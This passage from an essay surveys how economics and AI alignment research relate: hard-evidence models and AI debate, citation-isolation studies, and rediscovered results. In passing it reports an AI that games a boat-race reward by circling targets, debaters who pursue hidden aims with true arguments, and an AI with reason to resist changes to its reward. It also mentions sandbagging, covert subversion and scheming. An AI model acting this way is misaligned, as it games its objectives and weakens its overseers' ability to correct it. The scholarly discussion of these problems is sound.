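Economists were writing about competing advocates long before 2018, including Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in 1986, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in 1999, and Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in 2001. Economists who study evidence distinguish claims, which anyone can make, from hard evidence, which people can withhold but not forge. Bergemann and colleagues use hard evidence in their model of AI abilities and cite a 1986 article by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont for the approach.

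Suppose a used-car seller has a certificate scoring the car's condition from 1 to 10, and a buyer will pay in proportion to the score they expect. If the buyer assumes that a silent seller's car is average, at 5.5, every seller with a score of 6 or more will show the certificate. Silence then implies a score between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. This repeats until only a seller with a score of 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. A sufficiently sceptical buyer can therefore learn the car's score from a single self-interested seller.

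A naive buyer who always assumes 5.5 will overpay for bad cars. But suppose someone who wants the price to be low has a copy of the certificate. This rival will reveal every score below 5.5, and the seller will reveal every score above it, so competition between them lets even a naive buyer learn the truth, without the scepticism that was needed before.

Unlike the buyer, who lacks a document but would understand it at once, the judge of the prime-number debate already has all the relevant facts but can't process them in time. More documents would not help. Alice's first count is a claim, not hard evidence, and the rules of debate make her break it into smaller claims until the judge can check one. The debate still has to end with some hard evidence, and Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

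The experiments by Irving and colleagues are closer to the used-car case, because the debaters can't lie about a pixel. In one game, two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, Irving and colleagues conclude that Bob has admitted she is right. The sceptical buyer draws the same kind of inference from a seller's silence.

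Competition helps in both settings only if the rival can answer. A rival without a copy of the certificate can't expose a bad car, and an honest debater can't expose a lie without enough computing power to find it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this weakness in the original 2018 theory, which allowed the honest side exponentially many computing steps. Their new rules let the honest side use far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The new rules also work for AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original theory could not handle.

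### Would economics have changed the proposal?

Irving and colleagues suggested that a better understanding of when legal arguments lead to the truth would help people design debates. They cite psychologists on biased reasoning and a radio programme about competitive debating, but no economics. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also cites no economics, only earlier papers on debate and work in complexity theory.

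Models of hard evidence would not have changed the main theorem, because they don't address a judge who has the facts but too little time. The theorem's proof borrows a result, with credit, from a textbook on computation. Irving and colleagues also worked out for themselves what a judge can infer from silence. By the standards used here, debate and the economics of hard evidence share a similar idea but rest on different assumptions and lead to different results.

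Economics might have drawn earlier attention to what truthful debaters choose to leave out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with accurate arguments chosen to serve a hidden purpose. Mechanism design offers another way to make AI agents compete. Bergemann and colleagues study a pair of agents whose biases are unknown. They show that a designer can get both agents to act almost exactly as the human wants by making each agent's reward depend on the other's action, provided the designer knows enough about how the two biases are related.

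## What citation data show

A reference list shows what one paper cites, but a dozen such lists can't show how often two whole fields cite each other. Citation databases, which record millions of references, could in principle show this, but nobody seems to have published a direct measure for economics and alignment research. The nearest studies cover AI safety and AI ethics, research on language, computer science as a whole, and economics and its neighbouring fields.

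### Shares, collaborations and shared readers

The simplest measure of isolation is the share of one field's references that go to the other. If 100 alignment papers have 40 references each, and 40 of the 4,000 go to economics, the share is 1 per cent. The share is the same whether 40 papers each cite the same famous economist or one paper cites 40 economists and the other 99 cite none.

A single paper can distort the figures even in a large database. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, tracked how often sixteen other disciplines cited economics. Mathematics journals rarely did, apart from a sudden plateau around 2003. One article in a highly ranked journal caused the plateau by citing many game theory papers from economics journals. The researchers had smoothed their graph with a five-year average, which made that article's citations look like several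 years of interest.

A citation share also has to be compared with the average across fields. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examines natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Psychology is the third most cited field outside computer science among language researchers, but they cite it much less than the average field does. It receives 2.6 per cent of their citations, compared with an average of about 7.6 per cent. They send 7.6 per cent of their citations to linguistics, compared with an average of about 1.3 per cent.

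Measures of citation isolation also depend on the choice of denominator. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, report that 81 per cent of citations in economics stayed within the field in 1997, against 52 per cent in sociology. They also found that only 40 per cent of references in the *American Economic Review*, the profession's flagship journal, went to the top 25 economics journals from 2000 to 2009. This lower figure does not show that economists had begun to read more widely, because it is a share of all references, including those to books and lesser journals. Of the references to the top 25 journals in economics, political science or sociology, 97 per cent went to economics.

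Another measure is homophily, the share of links in a network, often co-authorships, that join members of the same group. A high figure may reflect only the sizes of the groups. If 95 of 100 researchers are economists and everyone chooses partners at random, about 90 per cent of the pairs will be from the same field. People can also use a theorem without meeting whoever proved it. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023), for example, reports that neuroscience papers involving AI cite increasingly similar disciplines to other neuroscience papers, even though the two groups of researchers remain socially segregated.

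Co-citation can be used to look for shared readers instead. Two works are co-cited when a third paper cites both, which can happen even if neither field cites the other. But a single survey can change this measure substantially. A survey that cites 50 papers from each field creates 2,500 co-cited pairs between the fields. Rawat and Rust's survey of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning must have created a great many in 2026, but that doesn't mean researchers in either field had changed what they read.

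*The Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) applies these ideas to computer science and economics, but it examines research on decentralised autonomous organisations (which run on shared software rules) rather than alignment. Direct citations between computer science and the combined field of business and economics made up only 6 per cent of the links in the network. The two sides were connected mainly by "boundary papers", which both cite.

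### A divide inside alignment research

The largest network study of alignment research, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), compares AI safety with AI ethics rather than alignment with economics. They associate AI safety with loss of control, deception and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics deals with present harms such as biased decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

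A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. The remaining 9.5 per cent were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way and built a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers. Their main result, a homophily of 83.1 per cent, measures who writes with whom rather than who cites whom, because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual contact.

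The separate figures for the two groups show how to read that number. Homophily was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. For each collaboration across the divide, there were therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Combining them gives

$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} = 0.831,$$

which is exactly the overall figure. So the calculation appears to leave out every collaboration that involved a mixed author, although mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the network. The 83.1 per cent describes the half of researchers who kept to one subject.

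The division among those researchers is still real. The network had 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so random pairing would have put about half of the collaborations within a group. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could be linked through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

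The researchers' claim that a few people hold the two communities together is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist in the same network even if authors were not divided into camps. Homophily was also lower, at 71.2 per cent, when the researchers linked papers that shared an author.

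None of these percentages can be used as estimates for economics, because the twelve conferences don't include AI papers published in economics journals. A comparable study of economics and alignment would first have to decide which papers count as alignment research, then combine data from journals, conferences, preprints and forum posts.

Deciding which papers count as AI safety research is difficult because the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no accepted boundary, according to *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO had to write its own definition and test it on its analysts. In ETO's *AI safety* figures for 2019 to 2024, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Roytburg and Miller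 found 2,874 pure safety papers. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covers "transformative" AI, aimed to cover nearly all formal research by safety-focused organisations from 2016 to 2020 and found about 360 items. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship in a hand-picked set of 200 papers.

These collections could easily cite economics at different rates, and even a list of the most cited papers depends on what each collection includes. A reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* pointed out that it included one 2019 paper on robustness but not another with the same first author and four times the citations. The missing paper would have topped that year's list by a wide margin. Including forum posts can matter just as much. The number of formal papers on technical safety in the database fell between 2019 and 2020, but the total rose when web content was counted.

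### How little computer scientists cite economics

Studies of larger fields can at least show how much economics an ordinary computer scientist cites. Wahle and colleagues traced the 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 papers on language processing. A program sorted the cited papers into 23 fields by title and abstract, with 86 per cent accuracy. Computer science received 81.8 per cent of the citations, and its share rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020.

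The four most cited fields outside computer science were linguistics, mathematics, psychology and sociology. Sociology received 1.0 per cent of all citations, so economics received no more than that. Economics accounts for just under 3 per cent of the 209 million papers in the database, which means language researchers cite it less than its size would suggest.

Wahle and colleagues also summarise the spread of citations in a single number. If *p*_*f* is the share that goes to field *f*, the index is

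$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2.$$

This is the probability that two randomly chosen citations go to different fields. It is 0 if all citations go to the same field and about 0.96 if they are spread evenly over all 23. According to the paper's abstract, it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

The size of that fall is doubtful, because other figures in the same paper contradict it. In the main text, the drop by 2020 is only 0.18, and almost the same pair of numbers as in the abstract is given for citations *to* language research instead of *from* it. The main text also gives an overall index of 0.57, but its shares for individual fields imply about 0.32. The growing share of citations going to computer science is better evidence that language researchers have turned inwards. In 1980 only one citation in twenty went to another paper on language processing, and by 2020 two in five did. That rise only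 brought the field close to the average, since most older disciplines cite themselves about as much.

Frequently cited papers on language processing used to draw on a wider range of fields than rarely cited ones, but in the 2010s this reversed. If alignment research followed the same pattern, counting economics citations only in its most cited papers would understate how much the rest of the field cites economics. The data end in 2022, so they miss most of the work on aligning chatbots.

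Angrist and colleagues tracked citations between economics and other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. They defined each discipline as a flagship journal and the journals it cites most. Computer science journals hardly cited economics before 1990. By the 2000s, about 1 per cent of their citations went to economics, roughly as many as went to psychology.

Two studies, using different databases and covering different parts of computer science, put the share at about 1 per cent or below. Neither covers alignment research specifically. The journal sets also leave out conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish most of their work.

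Not all mathematical subjects cited as little economics as computer science did. In operations research, which studies how to make the best use of limited resources, the share going to economics had roughly doubled since the late 1990s to around 13 per cent. Computer scientists also differed in which economics they cited. Researchers in most disciplines increasingly cited economists' empirical studies, while computer scientists turned more to theory. They favoured microeconomics, the kind of economics most relevant to alignment, which includes game theory and contract theory.

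Control theory is much closer to AI research than economics is. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of the literature cited in AI and machine learning comes from engineering, and describes close links in both directions with control and systems engineering. The 20 per cent also includes electrical engineering, so the share for control theory is smaller. Machine-learning researchers who cite engineering work on robot control may still not know Kalman's question about inferring a controller's objective.

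### What economists and other social scientists cite

Researchers disagree about economists' citation habits. Fourcade and colleagues compared the flagship journals of economics, political science and sociology. In the *American Political Science Review*, 4.1 per cent of references were to the top economics journals, while in the *American Economic Review*, 0.8 per cent were to the top political science journals and 0.3 per cent to the top sociology journals. During the 2000s, the flagship journal of American sociology cited the economist Gary Becker 41 times, while the *American Economic Review* cited Pierre Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, once.

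Fourcade and colleagues conclude that economics is especially insular. Angrist and colleagues agree that economists are less outward-looking than sociologists and political scientists, but find that psychologists have been even more insular since about 1990. They also find that economists have cited other social sciences more over time. Economists cited a group of seven disciplines, including computer science, medicine and statistics, about as much as psychologists and anthropologists did, and more than political scientists did. These figures give no evidence that economists are especially averse to computer science.

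Social scientists in general have been slow to cite AI research. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a database going back to 1950 to show that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. It also shows that citations from the social sciences have not kept up with the growing number of AI papers. Frank adds in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research with authors in industry. This probably affects alignment more than most subjects, because AI companies do so much alignment research.

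### The economics in twelve alignment papers

Unlike percentages for whole fields, a small sample of papers can show which economists alignment researchers cite and for what purpose. The twelve papers below date from 2016 to 2026 and concern misspecified rewards, human feedback or debate. They are the papers on these subjects whose use of economics came up in the earlier comparisons, except for surveys and forum posts. "Economics" here includes social choice theory and management research on incentives. The table records the kind of economics each paper cites, not how much of its reference list is economics.

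| Paper | Subject | Economics it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Rewards | Goodhart, and econometricians on estimation |
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018 | Rewards | Contract and incentive theory throughout |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Debate | None |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021 | Rewards | Kerr, and work on incomplete contracts |
| Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | Rewards | Goodhart |
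| Karwowski and colleagues, 2023 | Rewards | Goodhart, including a recent article with Hennessy |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | Human feedback | Social choice theory |
| Conitzer and colleagues, 2024 | Human feedback | Social choice theory |
| Ge and colleagues, 2024 | Human feedback | Social choice theory |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026 | Rewards | Holmström and Milgrom |
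| *Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026 | Debate | None |
| *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, 2026 | Human feedback | Social choice theory |

Ten of the twelve papers cite some economics, but only two cite Holmström and Milgrom, whose model of an agent with several tasks is the closest economic counterpart to much of the work on rewards. Three of the six papers on rewards cite Goodhart without citing Kerr, Baker, or Holmström and Milgrom. Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control, but he did not model how an agent responds to a bad measure, so citing him is weak evidence of familiarity with incentive theory.

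A paper's use of economics depends more on its subject than on its date. All four papers on human feedback draw on social choice theory, while neither paper on debate draws on any economics. Four of the five papers from 2024 onwards use economic theory directly, compared with three of the seven earlier ones, which is some sign of change over time. With so few papers, this could easily be chance, and three of those four recent papers are about voting rules.

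The sample is also less varied than it looks, because seven of the twelve papers come from three groups of co-authors. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote three of the papers, Joar Skalse co-wrote two others, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked together on another two. All twelve deal with questions that economists had also studied, so they probably cite more economics than a typical alignment paper does. The table can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. It also doesn't cover control theory, which matters mostly for inverse reinforcement learning, where Cao and colleagues cite both Kalman and the economists.

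### A paper that both sides cite

Recent papers that start from economic theory cite alignment research. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies how a designer should set the rules for an AI agent that acts repeatedly and whose current behaviour affects how much control it faces later. It describes "a growing economics literature" on delegation to AI, citing first a paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whose lead author is a computer scientist, and then papers by Fudenberg and Liang and by Bergemann, Koh and Morris.

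LaCroix, a philosopher, cites the same paper among alignment methods that use economic tools, alongside cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn. He takes his account of agency from the economics and management literature, including Kerr, and from Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. Counting *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, three works from 2026 cite this one article for the connection between the fields. Rauba and colleagues cite classic economists such as George Akerlof and Roger Myerson directly, along with experiments from 2024 and 2025 on language models that scheme.

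Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 article is a boundary paper, as the study of decentralised organisations uses the term. Its popularity shows that people in both fields now know there is a connection, but not that they have read the economics behind it, since an author can cite the article instead of Holmström and Milgrom.

Some contact between the two fields goes beyond citations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists mechanism design among the research problems for its Alignment Project, and a grant from that project supported the work of Bergemann and two colleagues. One of those colleagues, Andrew Koh, is affiliated with both Columbia University and Google DeepMind. This kind of contact will appear in citation counts only later, once other researchers have read and cited the results.

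On this evidence, citation isolation from economics is a fair description of some subjects in alignment research, but not of the field as a whole. It fits research on debate and, up to 2023, the theory of reward hacking, where researchers kept citing Goodhart but not the economists who had modelled the problem. Recent work on human feedback routinely cites voting theory. Contact between the fields has grown since 2024, mostly through social choice and mechanism design, though a handful of works still account for much of it.

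## Why the fields stayed apart

Researchers sometimes leave out earlier work that they know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell knew Holmström and Milgrom's work but didn't cite it in his paper with Zhuang on proxies. Slepnev, however, had never heard of Tennenholtz when he proved the same theorem.

Authors can also cite economics without using much of it. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) borrows Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison between incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards as an analogy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's article as mostly a conceptual framework, goes further and sets up a solvable principal-agent problem with a language model as the agent. An appendix credits the economists, including Holmström for a 1979 article.

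Failing to find a theorem and leaving out one you know probably have different causes. Unfamiliar vocabulary can explain only the first.

### Different words

LaCroix notes that the problem computer scientists call value alignment is more often called a "principal-agent problem" in economics, law and political science. Many narrower concepts also have two names.

| Term in economics | Term in alignment or machine learning | How close the match is |
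|---|---|---|
| Dynamic discrete choice | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | The same model, since 2010 |
| Multinomial logit | Softmax | The same formula |
| Maximal lottery | Von Neumann winner | The same rule |
| Distorted performance measure | Misspecified reward | A similar problem, with different theorems |
| Incomplete contract | Misspecified reward | An analogy |
| Hidden action | Covert subversion | The newer term covers one kind of hidden action |
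| Withholding hard evidence | Sandbagging | Close, if the evidence is a test result |
| Buying an agent out of an old contract | Making an AI indifferent to a change in its reward | An analogy |

Someone who knows only one term in a pair may search carefully and find nothing, as Slepnev and LaVictoire did. Searching for the right term can return too many papers to read. In 2019, Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers under "principal-agent", according to Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Spending one minute on each would take nearly two working years, so a newcomer needs someone to recommend a few.

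Differences in vocabulary only partly explain the separation. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues cited a textbook on discrete choice but still missed Rust's work, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described their subject as a principal-agent problem. Shared words can also mislead. Both fields use "agent", but an economist's agent usually already has its own aims, so a computer scientist might reasonably conclude that the economic theory is about something else.

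Surveys such as Rawat and Rust's now translate some of these terms. But alignment researchers keep coining new ones, so differing vocabulary is still one reason the fields remain apart in 2026.

### Where and how fast people publish

Many alignment researchers find even computer science conferences too slow, and economics journals take far longer. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time for writing.

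Researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that they avoided machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were busy with other things. Since machine learning was a neighbouring field, they were even less likely to write for economists.

Avoiding journals and conferences also means avoiding referees, who may recognise an old result. Forum readers do some of this checking. One found the mistake in *Freaky Fairness*, and Dai corrected Carlier and Davidson on rents. But forum readers can't point to work that none of them has read. Other kinds of outside checks seem to be rare too. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside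 audit or an external test of its central claim. With so few papers and a single coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

Slow journal publication is a poor explanation for the best-documented cases, because the missed work was old. Rust's model had been in print for 34 years when Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues posted their preprint, and Holmström and Milgrom's article for 31 years when Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking. The rediscovery of Rust's model still passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2024, perhaps because referees usually come from the author's own field and have the same gaps in their knowledge.

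Speed probably matters more because it leaves people little time to search. Speed also makes alignment research harder for economists to follow, since much of it appears on forums they don't read. Some of it may never be published. Transformer reports that AI companies began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described a large team of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts and commented mostly on how the drafts would look to outsiders. On this evidence, the barrier is higher now than when the field was small.

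### Who joins the field

People tend to cite what their teachers taught them, and most alignment researchers studied computer science or mathematics. Gillian Hadfield, by contrast, took a doctorate in economics at Stanford in the 1980s, and Paul Milgrom, of Holmström and Milgrom, was one of her teachers. Her first reaction to alignment research was "holy cow, these folks are all reinventing everything" (Patel 2025, *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*).

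One of Hadfield's examples was how to combine the interests of several people, a question economists had studied for generations. Another was a boat-racing game in which OpenAI had rewarded an AI for points. The AI scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race. Hadfield recalled that economists, too, used to respond to such failures by saying that somebody should have designed the contract better.

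She also said she learned enough computer science to contribute by asking her two sons, who were both in the field, "every stupid question" she wanted. She began discussing AI safety with one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in 2016 or 2017, and their conversations led to the article that people in both fields now cite for the connection between economics and alignment. Contact between the fields will be rare if it depends on this kind of luck.

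Hadfield can't program, but she thinks most social scientists with doctorates could learn how AI systems work if they spent the time, and she runs boot camps to teach them. Patel, who has studied only computer science, told her that he too was frustrated by how often machine-learning researchers reinvent things.

Survey evidence points the same way, although it concerns a different discipline. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and valued such studies less. Many respondents didn't know the methods well. Most came from a conference that deliberately mixes disciplines, so the survey may well understate the divide. Respondents had worked in the field for an average of only 4.4 years,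 which is little time to learn their own literature and another field's as well.

Other scholars emphasise the community that newcomers join. Bo and colleagues cite Ahmed and other critics, who argue that AI safety's close ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made its members think alike and excluded outsiders. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the money and time available, longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and rationalists here are the community around LessWrong. A student might join a university group, get career advice, read the forums and enter a prize competition, all within this community, without ever meeting an economist who works on contracts.

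Funding and hiring reinforce these ties. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which is associated with effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, said that taking on someone you already know is much easier than vetting a stranger.

There is good evidence that a shared community matters more than the subject of people's degrees. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, "reinvent" existing methods because they ignore the usual conferences, even though both groups belong to computer science. Tennenholtz is also a computer scientist, so Slepnev's rediscovery is as much evidence of a gap between a forum and universities as of one between computer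 science and economics. Mathematical training didn't stop Cao and colleagues from reading econometrics.

### What each side thought of the other

LessWrong members debated their neglect of academic work in 2011. One contributor pointed out that the forum's main philosophical positions had been standard for half a century among followers of the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who treated philosophy as continuous with science. Yudkowsky had once said he knew of no central collection of such philosophy, and in response the contributor listed philosophers who wrote it.

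Yudkowsky answered that he had worked out his views on ethics himself, as he needed them for thinking about AI, and only afterwards looked for the nearest equivalents in philosophy. He used the academic names to communicate, but didn't think the academic versions were good enough to build on. The contributor half agreed, saying it is sometimes easier to reinvent the wheel, and advised most readers to study statistics and AI instead of Quine.

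Other members disagreed about how much harm comes from neglecting existing literature. One said the community needed to work on "this whole 'virtue of scholarship' thing". Another argued that people who work in isolation make mistakes and reinvent things, but also have new ideas that they might have lost by engaging with the literature too early. A third suggested that ideas like Quine's become part of the general culture, so people reason from them without knowing their source. If so, some apparent rediscoveries come partly from the earlier work, much like the ideas Merton described that people take from reading they have forgotten.

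This attitude would explain why somebody who could find the earlier work might not bother to look for it. But the argument was about philosophy, and forum members were friendlier to economics. Yudkowsky had shared a blog with Hanson. Contempt also doesn't explain Slepnev's case, since he had searched for earlier work.

Academics were dismissive too. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also warned forum members that their more confident claims make established researchers see them as beginners who don't know how little they know. An economist who saw alignment researchers this way would have had no reason to look for theorems on LessWrong.

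Much of this hostility has gone. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold over three years.

### Economists ask for a model

Few economists took an interest in advanced AI before language models became widely used. In 2019 Hanson compared working on the agency problems of future AI to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. This lack of interest helps explain why nobody told computer scientists about the articles from the 1990s that they had overlooked, though it doesn't explain why they overlooked them. Hadfield recognised the overlap almost at once, and if more economists had been involved, somebody would probably have recognised it sooner.

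Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, blamed the alignment side. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. People who worried about COVID or climate change had models that others could inspect, dispute and test against data, he said, but after twenty years of discussion, people who worried about AI had none. He invited them to "join the discourse of science".

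*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes him, drew several kinds of reply. One commenter offered a 2022 report by Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the route to catastrophe into steps that must all happen. In such a model, five steps that are each 80 per cent likely would give an overall probability of 33 per cent. The same commenter thought this kind of model suited the subject badly and doubted that Cowen would like it.

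Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. Cowen agreed with the commenter that the simulation was interesting but not evidence. Its result depends on assumptions about two rates of improvement that nobody has measured.

Others rejected the request. One called any such model "pretense of knowledge", a phrase best known from the title of the Nobel lecture in which Friedrich Hayek criticised his fellow economists. Another asked how anyone ten million years ago could have built a testable model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to those of ground sloths. A more constructive reader offered $300 for a model of one part of the problem, how an AI's gains from improving itself would grow or shrink with each round.

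Economists mostly argue through models and have trouble engaging with a scenario told in prose, so Cowen's demand reflects a real obstacle. But he was wrong that no models existed. Two years earlier, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had published a theorem on flawed proxies that models one route to disaster mathematically, although nobody could test it against data as Cowen wanted. The people he asked either didn't know of it or didn't think it counted.

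Economists' lack of interest in AI is no longer much of a reason for the fields to stay apart. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter from Stanford's digital economy lab stating that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signatories include Cowen, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, according to a Cato Institute podcast. The four-sentence letter, quoted at length in Hürriyet Daily News' *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs*, singles out the risk of large-scale job loss. So most of the new attention concerns AI's effects on the economy, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris are still unusual in studying how to make AI do what people want.

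### Different aims

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given and change what the agent receives for each action, whereas alignment researchers try to change the preferences. If this difference is large enough, alignment researchers had good reason to ignore much of incentive theory, and part of the separation was ordinary specialisation.

The example of the owner and the manager shows what is at stake. Suppose hard work costs the manager *c* instead of 10. The bonus *b* then has to satisfy 0.8*b* − *c* ≥ 0.4*b*, so the owner pays *b* = 2.5*c*, and the manager's rent is

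$$0.8 \times 2.5c - c = c.$$

An economist treats *c* as fixed and looks for the best *b*. An engineer building the manager could set *c* to zero. The manager would then work without a bonus and earn no rent, so there would be nothing for a theory of bonuses to explain.

But the engineer has to succeed. Suppose the engineer aims for *c* = 4, so the owner offers a bonus of 10, but the training goes wrong and leaves *c* at 10. Working is now worth −2 to the manager and idling is worth 4, so the manager idles. The owner gets 36, less than the 40 an unpaid manager would have brought in. The owner is back in the economist's position, facing an agent with fixed preferences, and doesn't even know what those preferences are.

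Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made both halves of this argument in 2018, and also considered a designer who finds a better reward after training has begun. An AI that expects to gain 10 under the old reward and 6 under the new one has a reason to resist the change, just as a worker would refuse to trade a good contract for a worse one. An employer can make up the difference by paying the worker 4 more. Alignment researchers had separately studied how to make an AI indifferent to such changes, though they weren't optimistic that this would work for powerful systems.

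Language models have further weakened the case for separation. Bergemann and colleagues treat a model's preferences as a by-product of training rather than a choice by its designers. Phelps and Ranson, who tested GPT models on the shopping task, point out that most people use a model someone else trained, and that these people want different things. Training therefore can't give one model the preferences of all its principals.

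The difference in aims still matters when agents barely respond to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes language models that behave this way and cooperate too much in economic games. Better payoffs can't steer such agents, so somebody has to change their preferences first. Economists don't always take preferences as given, though. The paper treats changing them as a tradition within economic design too, comparable to selecting or shaping the preferences of people in a market.

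Alignment researchers had good reason to ignore most of the work on wages, risk-sharing and agency rents, because software has no salary to negotiate. But the difference between workers and software is a poor excuse for missing Baker's model. The mechanic in it wants little beyond earning the bonus and avoiding effort, so he behaves much like an agent trained on a flawed reward.

The two fields' aims partly overlap in inverse reinforcement learning, because identification, which worries econometricians, matters only to those engineers who want the learned reward to work in a new environment. In social choice, the preferences belong to people, whom neither field is trying to redesign. Theorems from both fields on programs that read each other also take the players' payoffs as given. The aims are therefore nearly the same in most of the cases where someone proved an old theorem again or rebuilt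 an old model. In those cases, the fields more likely stayed apart because they used different vocabulary and researchers had no colleague who knew the earlier work.

The remaining disagreement is over how much anyone needs to know about where an AI's preferences come from. Bergemann and colleagues compare their approach to an auctioneer's, who can raise money without understanding how the bidders' brains produce their choices. They regard research on the inner workings of AI as complementary to their own. Many alignment researchers consider it the main task, because they hope to correct a model's aims instead of bargaining with the model.

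## What the separation cost, and what joining the fields has produced

Rediscovering an old result may waste an afternoon, or it may mean that a field worked for years without a method another field already had. The two versions are fairly easy to date, but it is much harder to say what researchers would have done differently if they had known about the earlier one.

### How long the connections took

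The table below covers six results from the earlier comparisons. The date of the first link relies partly on *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026), which credits Stefano Ermon and colleagues with first observing, in 2015, that Rust's and Ziebart's models are equivalent.

| Result | Earlier version | Later version | Earliest known link | Years between versions | Years from earlier version to link |
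|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax model of sequential choices | Rust, 1987 | Ziebart and colleagues, 2010 | Ermon and colleagues, 2015 | 23 | 28 |
| The same model, derived again from hidden shocks | Rust, 1987 | Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues, 2021 | Rawat and Rust, 2026 | 34 | 39 |
| Choices do not single out a reward | Rust, 1994 | Ng and colleagues, 1999 | Cao and colleagues, 2021 | 5 | 27 |
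| Rewarding a measurable task distorts effort on others | Holmström and Milgrom, 1991 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018 | 25 | 27 |
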